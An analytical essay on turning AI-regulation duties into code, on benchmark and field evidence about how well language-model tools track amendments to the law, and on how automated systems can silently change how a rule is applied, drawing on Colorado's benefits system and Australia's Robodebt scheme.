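The lawyers and researchers Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes set out the main objection in *Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (2021), arguing that code is an interpretation of a law and not the law itself. Parliament enacts words, and courts have the final say on what they mean. A programmer who decides that bonuses count as income has chosen one reading. If officials then treat the program as the law, the programmer's reading replaces the court's. The authors see a use for code in developing and testing laws but oppose giving it the force of law.

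If code has no legal force of its own, a court can correct a faulty reading by checking the text of the law, as the US Supreme Court did with the insurance rule missing from the US Code.

Following a regulator's official code may not protect a firm from penalties. Goldman Sachs relied on an EU regulator's incomplete list and was still fined. A firm that relied on a regulator's faulty code could be fined too, unless the regulator had promised not to penalise it.

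Supporters of shared code reply that firms already turn rules into code, but privately. Each bank's reporting system contains hundreds of small decisions like the one about bonuses, and few people outside the bank can see them. In the UK survey, inconsistent interpretation was one of the biggest costs. People can at least criticize an agreed public reading, and one correction fixes it for everybody.

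This reply is convincing for reporting rules, where regulators need every firm to fill in a field the same way. But a mistake in shared code affects every firm that uses it, and comparing those firms will no longer reveal it. An industry committee may also prefer interpretations that suit its members, so it matters whether the regulator takes part.

In Canada, the Ontario Securities Commission is reviewing ISDA's code for the current reporting manual and working with ISDA to code the next version. Strate, the trade repository for South Africa's planned derivatives reporting, will publish the reporting rules as code before reporting begins. Both arrangements let firms question an interpretation of the rules before it affects their reports.

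Users also need to know why the committee chose a particular reading of a rule. Without a record of the reasons, an outsider would have trouble telling a deliberate interpretation from a bug. In October 2025 ISDA asked for bids to build a tool that would use AI to connect coding decisions to the rules and to the minutes of its working groups (ISDA, 2025). It launched the tool a year later (Srinivasan, 2026, *ISDA launches AI-driven DRR traceability tool*). With it, a firm can look up any field in a report and see the reason for its contents.

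The reply is weaker where lawmakers deliberately left a decision to each firm. The UK team acknowledged that parts of regulation depend on a firm's own situation, so a single interpretation may not suit every firm. Many AI duties also depend on the firm's situation.

### Which AI duties could be code?

The table sorts six duties, roughly from the easiest to code to the hardest.

| Duty | What code can do | What a person has to decide |
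| --- | --- | --- |
| Start date of the high-risk duties (AI Act, Article 113) | Look up the date for each category of system | Which category a system belongs to |
| Registering a high-risk system in the EU | Check that no field is empty | Whether the entries are true |
| Reporting a critical safety incident (New York and California) | Calculate the deadline and alert the owner | Whether an event counts, and when the time starts |
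| Explaining an adverse decision within 30 days (Colorado) | Track each case and flag late ones | Whether the explanation is accurate and clear |
| Human oversight of a high-risk system (AI Act) | Record who reviewed a result, for how long and with what outcome | Whether the oversight is appropriate |
| Grace period for existing systems (AI Act, Article 111(2)) | List every change to the system since the cut-off | Whether a design change is significant |

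Deadlines for reporting incidents are a good candidate for code. If the clock starts at 9 a.m. on Friday 8 January 2027, New York's 72 hours end at 9 a.m. on Monday and California's 15 days end on 23 January. A program can calculate the deadline for every state and update it when a legislature changes a number. The EU's computing threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk is also a good candidate. The Commission can change it by delegated act, and in code it would be a single figure, like the 15% in the mortgage rule.

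The wording of the cut-off in Article 111(2) fits more than one date, so a programmer would have to pick one. A company that recorded that date as an assumption in its obligation register could find and change it later. If a software supplier picked the date without telling anyone, the company might not know there was a choice.

Shared code for these simpler duties would also need shared data. ISDA could build on an existing way of describing a trade, but companies have no equally established format for describing an AI system, its purpose and the decisions it affects. Agreeing on one would probably be the first job, as PA Consulting advised for UK reporting, and it could take a while. The banks in ISDA's study needed at least a year for their first implementation, while Colorado gave companies seven and a half months.

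Deciding whether oversight is "appropriate" is a different kind of problem because better data would not settle it. Suppose an employer's software counts a review as adequate if a recruiter spends at least two minutes on an application. This check is useful because it flags a recruiter who approves 100 applications in ten minutes and so is not reading them. But the employer chose the two-minute figure, which has no basis in the Act. A recruiter can leave a file open for two minutes without reading it, and a good one may need only one minute for a simple case. A regulator would want to know whether the recruiter understood the software's output and could overrule it.

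Lawmakers could replace some of these words with tests that a computer can apply. For example, they could define a "significant" design change as any new training data or any new purpose. Companies would then know which changes count. But a minor retraining to fix a spelling problem would end the grace period, while a harmful change that nobody had thought to list would not. Lawmakers use words like "significant" partly so that a rule will also work for systems they cannot foresee.

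The Commission could take a middle course by publishing guidance with examples of changes that are clearly significant and changes that clearly are not. A company could write the examples into code and send every other change to a named person, who would record the reason for each decision.

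## How reliably do AI tools detect and apply rule changes?

When a rule is written as code, people still have to read each amendment and translate it into code. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can process the amendment directly. Researchers and companies have used them to build tools that find rule changes, answer legal questions, compare new rules with company policies and merge amendments into older texts. Results vary a lot between these tasks, and most of the tests used models that now have newer versions.

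### Why a model falls behind the law

A language model learns from text that ends on some date, called the training cutoff. Its answers can reflect a later law only if the company trains it further or other software supplies newer text. For example, if someone asked a model with a cutoff in spring 2026 when the AI Act's duties for Annex III uses begin, it would probably answer from memory that they begin on 2 August 2026, which was the legal start date until July.

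A later training cutoff helps only partly. Lawyers, journalists and companies wrote about the August 2026 date for two years, and many of those pages are still online. The new date has been law only since July, so a model trained today would probably still have more training text with the old date.

Web search finds newer pages, but it mixes them with the 2024 Act, drafts of the amendment and outdated summaries. A company's own search index can have the same problem if it holds several versions of a law without their dates. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a schedule to the UK's Localism Act 2011, whose 2012 and 2022 versions differ in one paragraph of a file of about 105 kilobytes. Search software usually ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so it would score these two versions almost the same.

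*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. "Post-cutoff staleness" is applying a rule that lawmakers have since replaced. "Recency bias" is applying the newest rule to events that an older version governs, which is an error because courts usually apply the law as it stood when the events happened.

### Filtering by date

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches relevant passages from a collection of documents and passes them to the model along with the question. The collection has to be kept up to date. *RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) describes a compliance assistant for the drug company Roche that does this by comparing each file's timestamp and checksum, a short code that changes when the file's contents do, and then processing only new, changed or deleted files.

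Even when an AI tool has current copies of the rules, a file's date doesn't show when a rule applies. Each version of a provision needs its own legal dates, as in the Akoma Ntoso format. *An Ontology-Driven Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (2025) describes a similar design for Brazilian law.

Prior and colleagues tested date filtering on German law. Their system works like this:

1. Software finds the date of the events in the question.
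2. The model names the statute that probably applies.
3. Software discards every version that was not valid on that date.
4. It fetches a few of the remaining provisions, either by similarity or by having the model choose from the statute's table of contents.
5. The model answers from those provisions.

The test had 312 questions whose answers depend on which version of the law applies. In one, a tenant facing eviction emails an objection in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter that January. In another, an auditor's careless work in March 2020 cost a company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, the cap at the time, although the cap is now €1.5 million.

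The table shows how often each model reached a fully correct conclusion. The last column is for the version that uses the table of contents.

| Questions | Model | Memory only | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law changed after the cutoff (115) | GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83% |
| An older version governs (113) | GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
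| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 81% |
| | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44% |

Date filtering beat web search for every model, though only slightly for DeepSeek. Scores from memory are inflated because many questions have a yes-or-no answer, which a guess gets right half the time. When the law had changed after the cutoff, neither model gave fully correct reasoning from memory on any question. With date filtering, which supplied the right text, their reasoning was fully correct on 46% and 50% of these questions.

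The memory-only test may also have been too hard. Its instructions told the model to rely only on the legal texts provided, but none were provided. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions.

Step 1 was easy in these questions because a simple pattern search could find the date. Real cases often have several dates, and someone has to decide which one counts. Under the AI Act's grace period, for example, the dates of the first sale and of any significant design change both matter. The database also has to store a rule's date of application separately from its date of entry into force, or the filter would return rules such as the "nudification" ban too early.

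### Old law or new law?

China replaced several older statutes with a single Civil Code in 2021, and its courts still apply the older statutes to many earlier events. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models could choose the right version of the law. They collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, removed the court's reasoning, and asked the models to identify the provisions that applied. Each model answered samples of 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases, repeated four times.

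With reasoning modes on, all nine models scored above 70% when the Civil Code governed and below 25% when an older statute did. On the old-law cases, GPT-5.4 scored 24%, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 14%, and Claude Opus 4.6 1 to 3%. In most errors, the model cited the Civil Code where the older law applied.

Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the low scores on old-law cases, because the same models did well on two short quizzes. They scored 88 to 100% on matching provisions to the right statute and above 80% on the rules for choosing between old and new law. Adding a short hint about those rules to the prompt raised Gemini's score on old-law cases to about 50% and GPT-5.4's to more than 40%, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near 10%. A hint is easy to add and worth including, but it does not make these answers safe to use.

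*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Perplexity and Meta AI on Indian contract law. They scored 80 to 100% on long-settled questions, but 70%, 60% and 50% respectively on ten cases about remedies, including changes that parliament made in 2018. The paper hypothesizes that older case law has too much influence on the answers, but its design cannot confirm this. With only ten cases, each answer moves a score by ten points.

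Both results could be true if a model tends towards whichever version is more prominent in its training text. In the German test, Prior and colleagues found clear signs of recency bias only with web search, where answers about events before late 2014 scored markedly worse. A company can't correct for a model's errors by assuming they go in one direction.

Supplying the right version doesn't guarantee the right answer either. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 13 models on Thai legal questions, giving them the sections that the court had cited. For sections that lawmakers had since repealed, the models agreed with the court 58.4% of the time when given the wording then in force, and 53.9% when given current law. For unchanged sections, they agreed about 61% of the time. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), models cited the correct provision at most 70.3% of the time,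 even when it was in the prompt.

Newer models would probably score higher on all of these tests. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, both newer than any model in the German or Chinese tests, ranked first and second among 27 models on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, scoring 55% and 50% under strict marking. That benchmark covers US law and is not specifically about amendments. Both models already have successors.

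### Four months beside a compliance team

The tests above use questions with known answers. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports on a tool that a financial institution used daily from October 2025 to January 2026. The tool covers the rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the EU's investment services rules (MiFID II) and the international bank capital standards (Basel III).

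Every night, the system collects new documents and extracts the duties in them. It looks up related provisions in a map of 12,847 provisions and the references between them. It then compares each duty with the firm's internal policies and flags a possible gap where no policy seems to cover the duty. Twelve analysts reviewed the results while the firm's manual process continued.

| Result over four months | Number |
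| --- | --- |
| Rule updates processed | 9,847 |
| Possible gaps flagged | 1,243 |
| Flagged gaps that analysts confirmed | 1,127 |
| Gaps the tool missed but the manual process found | 47 |

Precision is the share of flagged gaps that were real, and recall is the share of real gaps that the tool flagged:

```
precision = 1,127 ÷ 1,243           = 90.7%
recall    = 1,127 ÷ (1,127 + 47)    = 96.0%
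```

The precision figure means that about one warning in ten was false. The team had set the tool to flag more doubtful cases so that it would catch more gaps. This was sensible, since missing a duty usually does more harm than spending a few minutes on a false alarm.

#### Why recall may be lower

The 47 missed gaps are only the ones that staff found, so a gap that both the tool and the staff missed isn't counted. Guo and colleagues estimate that recall would still be 95.6% if the manual process caught only 90% of gaps. But this assumes that the tool and the staff miss gaps independently, and they may well miss the same ones. Fourteen of the 47 involved duties that the EU's investment rules imply but don't state, and a tired analyst could easily overlook those too.

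If both had missed another 50 gaps, recall would be 92%. With another 200, it would be 82%. Nobody knows the real number.

Recall is easier to measure when experts have already worked out all the answers. Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026), in *CTRAG*, measured it this way at a Big Four accounting firm, using 240 compliance questions about a company's documents. Analysts had already marked each question pass or fail, and the tool had a recall of 85%. The task is different, so the lower figure doesn't show that the tool is worse.

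#### Amendments and cross-references

Chains of amendments to Basel III accounted for 23 of the 47 missed gaps. In such a chain, one document changes another that refers to a third, so the tool has to combine all three to find the current duty.

Guo and colleagues also measured "grounding accuracy", meaning how often the source provisions support what the tool wrote. It fell as the number of cross-references in a duty rose:

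| Cross-references in the duty | Grounding accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 97.1% |
| 1 | 93.4% |
| 2 | 89.8% |
| 3 or more | 84.6% |

The figure for conditional duties spread over several articles was about 79%, based on only 38 cases. Another model did this checking and agreed with human experts 91.8% of the time. Most disagreements involved confusion between neighbouring provisions, such as Article 25(1) and Article 25(2).

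Some AI rules also depend on chains of cross-references, such as the AI Act's grace period for existing systems.

#### Delay

The tool updates its map of provisions at night, so it handles a new rule less well at first. Until the map is updated, the tool searches by similarity alone. Guo and colleagues give the delay as 18 hours, but they call this the median in one place and the maximum in another, so the usual delay is unclear. In a separate test, the tool's score for detecting gaps, which combines precision and recall, fell by 4.6 points without the map.

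An 18-hour delay matters little for a rule that takes effect in six months, but it could matter for an emergency order. Unfamiliar wording can also cause trouble. When a Basel III amendment had an unusual structure, the tool's confidence scores dropped. The team noticed within six hours and retrained the tool within 48 hours.

#### Analysts who accepted the output unchecked

In the first two weeks, 34% of analysts accepted the tool's output without checking it themselves. The team then started showing confidence scores and ran weekly exercises in which analysts reviewed outputs with deliberate errors. By the third month, the share had fallen to 12%. Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of twelve, so the figures may count outputs rather than analysts.

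Analysts fully rechecked 78% of outputs in the first month but only 23% in the fourth. Over the same period, the share of outputs they overruled fell from 11.4% to 6.1%, and measured precision rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. The tool may have improved, but analysts who check less will also find fewer errors, and the precision figure counts any output they confirmed as correct. The exercises with deliberate errors could help settle this if the firm published how many of those errors analysts caught each month.

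For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 people in fields such as law and healthcare in 2024. Many treated every AI output as an unverified draft, and one analyst complained that the tool only added to the "auditing" workload.

#### Cost

The tool raised the firm's monthly spending by 7%, from $45,000 for the manual process alone to $48,200. Analysts needed about 15 minutes per update instead of 47, but spending on analysts fell only from $45,000 to $37,000 a month, and the computers cost $11,200 a month.

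Guo and colleagues project savings of 26% and later 55% once people stop reviewing the less serious findings. But those reviews helped produce the good results so far, and nobody has yet measured how the tool performs without them. Connecting the tool to the firm's existing compliance software took about three months, as long as developing the model.

One of the three authors works for the company Stellaris AI, which also supported the research. The underlying model is a small version of Llama 3 from 2024, so a current model might handle long chains of amendments better, but it would not solve the problem of gaps that everybody misses.

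### Asking a model to consolidate a law

Official editors sometimes take a long time to merge an amendment. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) reports that a German data protection law that took effect in May 2024 was still missing from the official consolidated text in July 2025. It also describes a 2019 case in which a German court restricted matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium under noise limits that lawmakers had relaxed two years earlier.

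Older tools rely on fixed patterns, such as "the word X is replaced by Y". A Japanese system with only sixteen patterns reached 99.47% accuracy on clean files. The French tool Legistix automated 93% of the operations that editors had done by hand, according to *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023), and some of the remaining cases were ambiguous even to people. Fixed patterns fail when lawmakers depart from their usual wording, as they did with the AI Act's new definition of "safety component". A language model can probably handle such departures.

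Results from language models have been much weaker so far. In *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation*, Etcheverry, Real and Chavallard (2025) tested two models on France's 2024 budget bill, which made 1,399 changes to 606 articles of law. GPT-4 could process 91.3% of the cases and got 61.4% of those right, or about 56% overall. A smaller model trained for the task got 63.2% right but could process only half of the cases. The comparison may favour GPT-4, because the researchers made their answer key by correcting its output.

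Prior, Hof and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini apply 908 amendments to four German codes and compared the results with the official text:

| | Exact match | Average similarity in meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One amendment | 50.3% | 97.8% |
| A chain of amendments (2.8 on average) | 20.5% | 97.3% |

Errors accumulate in a chain of amendments because a later amendment may change words that an earlier one should have inserted. If half of single steps are correct and errors are independent, about 15% of chains of this length would be correct, which is close to the actual figure.

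The similarity scores are nearly useless here. If a model writes "may" instead of "must" in a 200-word paragraph, 99.5% of the words are still correct, but the duty is gone. A lawyer graded 100 of the texts that did not match exactly. In 36 the error materially changed the provision, and in another 12 it made a major change or affected people's rights. Of the 100 texts, 78 needed only minor edits, but someone had to find the errors first.

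Some of these errors arose because the researchers had to extract the amendments from multi-column PDFs, which introduced mistakes, especially in the tax code. But they also left out retroactive amendments, which would have made the task harder.

GPT-4.1-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2025, so today's best models would probably do much better. Tests of these models should count exact matches, as *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026) does in comparing how well models convert bills into structured files. It checks every word that a bill inserts or deletes, including capitalization.

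A safer design would use the model only to turn each amendment into a list of operations, such as "in Article 10, replace 'August' with 'December'". Ordinary software would then carry out those operations and change nothing else. A reviewer could check a short list against the Official Journal more easily than a whole rewritten law.

### Which tasks to delegate

The table sorts the tasks by how much a company can reasonably hand over on this evidence.

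| Task | What the tool can do | What a person should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watching official sources | Collect every new document | Check now and then that no source is missing |
| Sorting updates | Flag possible gaps, including doubtful ones | Decide on each flag and check a sample of the rest |
| Finding the text for a given day | Fetch it from a collection with legal dates | Choose the day, and check its meaning where several dates matter |
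| Consolidating a law | Draft the text or list the operations | Compare every change with the amending act |
| Deciding whether old or new law governs | Point out that more than one version exists | Decide, as a lawyer |
| Following chains of amendments | Gather the documents | Have a lawyer read them in full |
| Applying words such as "significant" | Collect the relevant facts | Decide and record the reason, since a model's answer can change with the wording of the question |

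The sample in the second row matters most because it is the only way to find gaps that the tool and everyone else missed. The reviewers should not see the tool's output first, and the sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers check 300 random updates that the tool did not flag and find no gaps, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such updates contain one. At the firm that Guo and colleagues studied, roughly 8,600 updates went unflagged in four months, so even after that result, as many as 86 of them could contain gaps.

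## How can an automated system change what a rule means without anyone deciding it?

Sampling a tool's output shows how well it works today, but the tool may behave differently after its next update. Suppose that in 2028 a company sells software that ranks job applicants and relies on the AI Act's grace period for systems already on the market. The company loses the grace period once the software's design changes significantly, and its engineers release about 600 updates a year. A language model assistant labels each update "significant" or "not significant", and a lawyer sees only the significant ones.

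In the first year, the assistant labels 30 updates as significant. The supplier then replaces the model with a newer version, and in the second year the assistant labels 18, although the engineers are doing the same kind of work and Article 111(2) has not changed. For example, when the engineers retrained the software on recent applications, the old version sent the update to the lawyer because retraining can change which applicants rank highest, but the new version labels such updates routine maintenance.

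This is silent reinterpretation, in which an automated system starts applying a rule differently without any accountable person deciding, recording or announcing the change. The law is the same, and a court would still apply its own reading of "significant", but the company now follows a looser rule than it did a year ago. If even one of the 12 missing updates was significant, the company has been selling a high-risk system without meeting the high-risk duties since it released that update.

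Nobody at the company is likely to notice. A drop from 30 flags a year to 18 means four or five a quarter instead of seven or eight, which looks like a quiet quarter. The lawyer has no reason to ask about files that never arrived. The new reading may be right, since lawmakers left the word open to interpretation. Even so, the company should have made the choice itself, and it should recheck what it did under the old reading.

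### Five ways it can happen

| What changes | In the example | Who is likely to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | The new version treats retraining as routine | The supplier, and anyone who reads its release notes |
| The prompt | After complaints from product teams, an engineer adds "avoid unnecessary warnings" | The engineer |
| The search index | An automatic refresh adds an old internal memo that calls retraining routine | Possibly nobody |
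| The stored law | A faulty merge of the 2026 amendment keeps the old cut-off date, so the assistant treats the product as outside the grace period | Nobody, until someone checks the Official Journal |
| The code | A programmer turns "significant" into "more than 10% of the training data is new" | The programmer |

The engineer wants to reduce warnings and the programmer needs a number. Both make decisions, but neither sets out to interpret the AI Act for the company. Their decisions still build an interpretation into the software, as happened with the shared reporting code in finance.

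Reordering the questions in a prompt can change how a model applies a rule, but few engineers would think of that as a legal change. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had four small models check 49 AI responses against criteria from the AI Act, data protection law and other sources. The models matched the human annotations 51.5% to 69.1% of the time. Asking the same questions in a different order lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Larger models are probably less sensitive to question order.

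### How steady are the answers?

An automated system's answers can change even when nobody has changed anything. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals cases in which the judges had split two to one. They summarized each case in five paragraphs, with the best arguments for both sides, and asked three models who should win. They asked each model every question 20 times in identical words, with the randomness setting at zero. The table shows how often at least one of the 20 answers differed from the rest.

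| Model (late 2024 version) | Questions with inconsistent answers |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% |

A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time, much as the judges had. All three models gave inconsistent answers on only 24 questions, so a question that one supplier's model answers consistently may get varying answers from another's. The questions were chosen to be hard and the measure is strict, so everyday questions should get more consistent answers, but a word like "significant" will produce hard cases too.

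Rewording the question can also change a model's verdict. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a satnav counts as a car "accessory". They asked about each dispute in nine ways, for example asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or asking whether the customer is *not* covered. The verdict stayed the same across all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, and GPT-4 accounted for five of them.

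Current products are probably more consistent than this test suggests. Most of the models were small, several had not been trained to follow instructions, and one dated from 2019. Some of the questions also contained double negatives, which confuse people too. But even when Purushothama and colleagues left out the four most troublesome phrasings, the models were consistent only about a third of the time.

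Newer models do much better on at least some tasks. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated with AI models an experiment that other researchers had run on 61 US federal judges. In the test case, a car accident happens in one state, both people involved live in another, and the court must choose which state's law governs the damages. A Wyoming court uses the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court uses the law of the state with the closest connection to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the shared home state. GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same.

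The results for older models show that an upgrade can change how a tool applies the law. GPT-4o followed the law 90% of the time. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released about a year later, followed it 50% of the time, because it got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong. It seems to have favoured the shared home state whatever the rule was. Without any change in the law, a firm that moved its tool from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would in effect have dropped Wyoming's rule, and moving on to GPT-5 would have restored it.

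The experiment's materials described a Kansas cap on damages that the state's supreme court had struck down in 2019. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 whether Kansas had such a cap, it answered yes every time, in line with the materials. This suited the experiment, but in a company's tool, the same behaviour means that one outdated document in the search index can change the result.

#### What an average hides

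Companies often have to upgrade because suppliers retire old models on a published schedule. Many check average benchmark scores before switching. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested how much average scores leave out. In July and August 2026, they asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 public test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

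| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions that got better | Questions that got worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

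These are general tests, not tests of legal work, and all three models already have successors. But the pattern matters for a legal tool. Every average rose on the first upgrade, so a company that looked only at averages would have missed that the new model did worse on one instruction-following question in twelve.

The 3.9-point drop in the last row shrank to 0.04 when the scoring ignored differences in formatting, so GPT-5.6 Sol still did what the instructions asked but less often in the exact format they specified. That can be enough to cause a silent change. Suppose the company's software looks for the word "significant" at the start of each reply and files everything else as routine. If the new version starts its replies with a heading, the lawyer stops getting files even though the model interprets the law exactly as before.

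### Colorado's benefits system

Software was misapplying rules long before language models. From September 2004 to April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the computer system that Colorado used for its public benefits, according to Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*. The system worked out who qualified for programmes such as food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Among other things, it:

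- refused Medicaid to patients with breast and cervical cancer, using income and asset limits that had no basis in federal or state law
- refused Medicaid to pregnant women, contrary to federal law
- stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law
- gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify.

A contractor, EDS, built the software, but state employees wrote the benefits policy into its decision tables. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system and attributed some of the errors to programmers who had misread the policy. Citron treats the programmers' changes to who got health care as inadvertent, so this is a fairly pure case of silent reinterpretation.

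The mistakes came to light because there were so many of them. The system made up to 11,000 errors a month, and a state audit found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications it sampled and in 41% of the Medicaid cases. Residents sued. Even known mistakes could take a long time to fix. The *Denver Post* reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but the state didn't correct the rule until March 2007. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered made-up data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds.

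Hundreds of thousands of decisions were wrong, and people lost benefits. The state also issued food stamps it should not have, and the federal government claimed about $11.2 million from it. An appeals board reduced the claim to about $10.9 million.

Colorado's caseworkers reviewed the computer's decisions and had the final say, but that did not prevent any of this. Citron points to research showing that people tend to trust a computer's answers and so search less for evidence against them. She notes that Colorado was an extreme case, and that illegal rules might stay in a system permanently if its errors were less dramatic.

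An automated error also affects more people than an ordinary mistake. A caseworker who misreads a rule gets it wrong for their own clients, but a wrong line in a decision table applies to everyone in the state, so it works like a new regulation adopted without public comment. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that the people affected had trouble finding out which rule had caused the decision, because such systems kept no checkable record of their reasoning.

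Colorado's officials could at least open the decision tables and count the wrong rules. Ho, a law professor at Stanford, quotes a state agency's claim that its benefits AI "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". If that is literally true, the system has no such tables, and officials can find out how it applies a rule only by testing it on cases.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is often mentioned alongside Colorado's system, but it went wrong for a different reason. Some officials knew from the start that its method did not match the law.

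The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid out benefits, developed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Its software took a person's income for a longer period, typically a year, and spread it evenly over the fortnights, but the law required officials to assess earnings fortnight by fortnight. In a hypothetical case, someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses their job, and correctly claims benefits in the second half. Averaging gives them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, even those when they earned nothing, so the software calculates a debt they do not owe.

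In November 2014 David Mason, an official at the Department of Social Services, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In January 2015 another manager at the department said that the scheme would need a change in the law. The government included the scheme in that year's budget without changing the law.

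The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that the minister, Scott Morrison, knew that DSS had advised changing the law. It also found that the budget proposal completely reversed the legal position without explaining why. North Coast Voices, a political blog, reprints both passages. Morrison has rejected the findings about him.

DSS seems not to have shared the written legal advice it had requested. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported from the Commission's hearings that a DSS lawyer had found no evidence that her department gave the advice to DHS before the scheme began. DHS asked for legal advice three times in 2015 but never directly asked whether averaging was lawful.

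People who received the debt notices warned that something was wrong. The robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Commission, which published its report in July 2023, heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

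Robodebt therefore fits only part of the definition of silent reinterpretation. People chose the method, and some of them objected in writing. But nobody announced that the government was now reading the income rules differently, and the software applied the new reading to hundreds of thousands of people. Technical tests would not have helped, because the program worked as its designers intended. Some of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations instead cover what officials must write down before a scheme starts. The Commission asks that budget proposals state whether the government's own solicitor has reviewed and agreed with the legal advice, and that the departments document the assumptions behind measures like this one.

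### When an agency has to admit a change

US agencies already have a legal duty that would rule out some of this. The leading case is *FCC v. Fox* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission, which polices indecency on broadcast television, had long tolerated a single stray swear word. In 2004 it changed its policy, and it then found two Fox broadcasts of an awards show indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the change five to four. The majority held that an agency need not prove that its new policy is better than the old one, but must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons. It must explain more if people have relied heavily on the old policy, or if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact.

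The FCC had openly admitted its change, but the Labor Department barely explained the similar change at issue in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). Since 1978 the department had treated service advisers at car dealerships, who talk customers through repairs, as exempt from overtime pay. In 2011 it ended the exemption by regulation, although dealers had built their pay arrangements around it. The Supreme Court refused to defer to the regulation. These cases and the dispute over mortgage-loan officers show that an agency can reverse an interpretation without asking the public first, but it must acknowledge the change.

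The European Parliament and Council did something similar when they narrowed the AI Act's definition of "safety component" in 2026. They wrote in a recital that the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. A manufacturer who disagrees at least knows when and why the definition changed.

The American duty to acknowledge and explain a change helps less when nobody notices it, because an agency can only acknowledge a change it knows about. Colorado's officials did not know that they had a new policy on cancer patients. Both Supreme Court cases concerned deliberate changes by officials, so it is unclear how a court would treat one caused by a software update. The duty also applies only to agencies, so the company with the job-ranking software does not have to explain to anyone when its interpretation of "significant" changes.

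### People drift too

People also change how they read the law. The Labor Department read the same 2004 regulations in opposite ways within four years. In the accident experiment, only 52% of the 61 judges' decisions followed the law as the designers defined it. That figure measures how much judges differ from each other, not whether any of them changes over time. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks, and Posner and Saran doubt that all of the departures were mistakes, because South Dakota's test leaves room for judgement. Still, there is little reason to expect a panel of tired people to be more consistent than a careful model.

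Models can be steadier than experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same answers to a Thai bar exam. They all agreed within a set tolerance where the grading rules settled the matter. Where the rules did not cover an issue, the examiners split two to one between two reasonable readings, and 22 of the 26 models matched or came close to the majority's.

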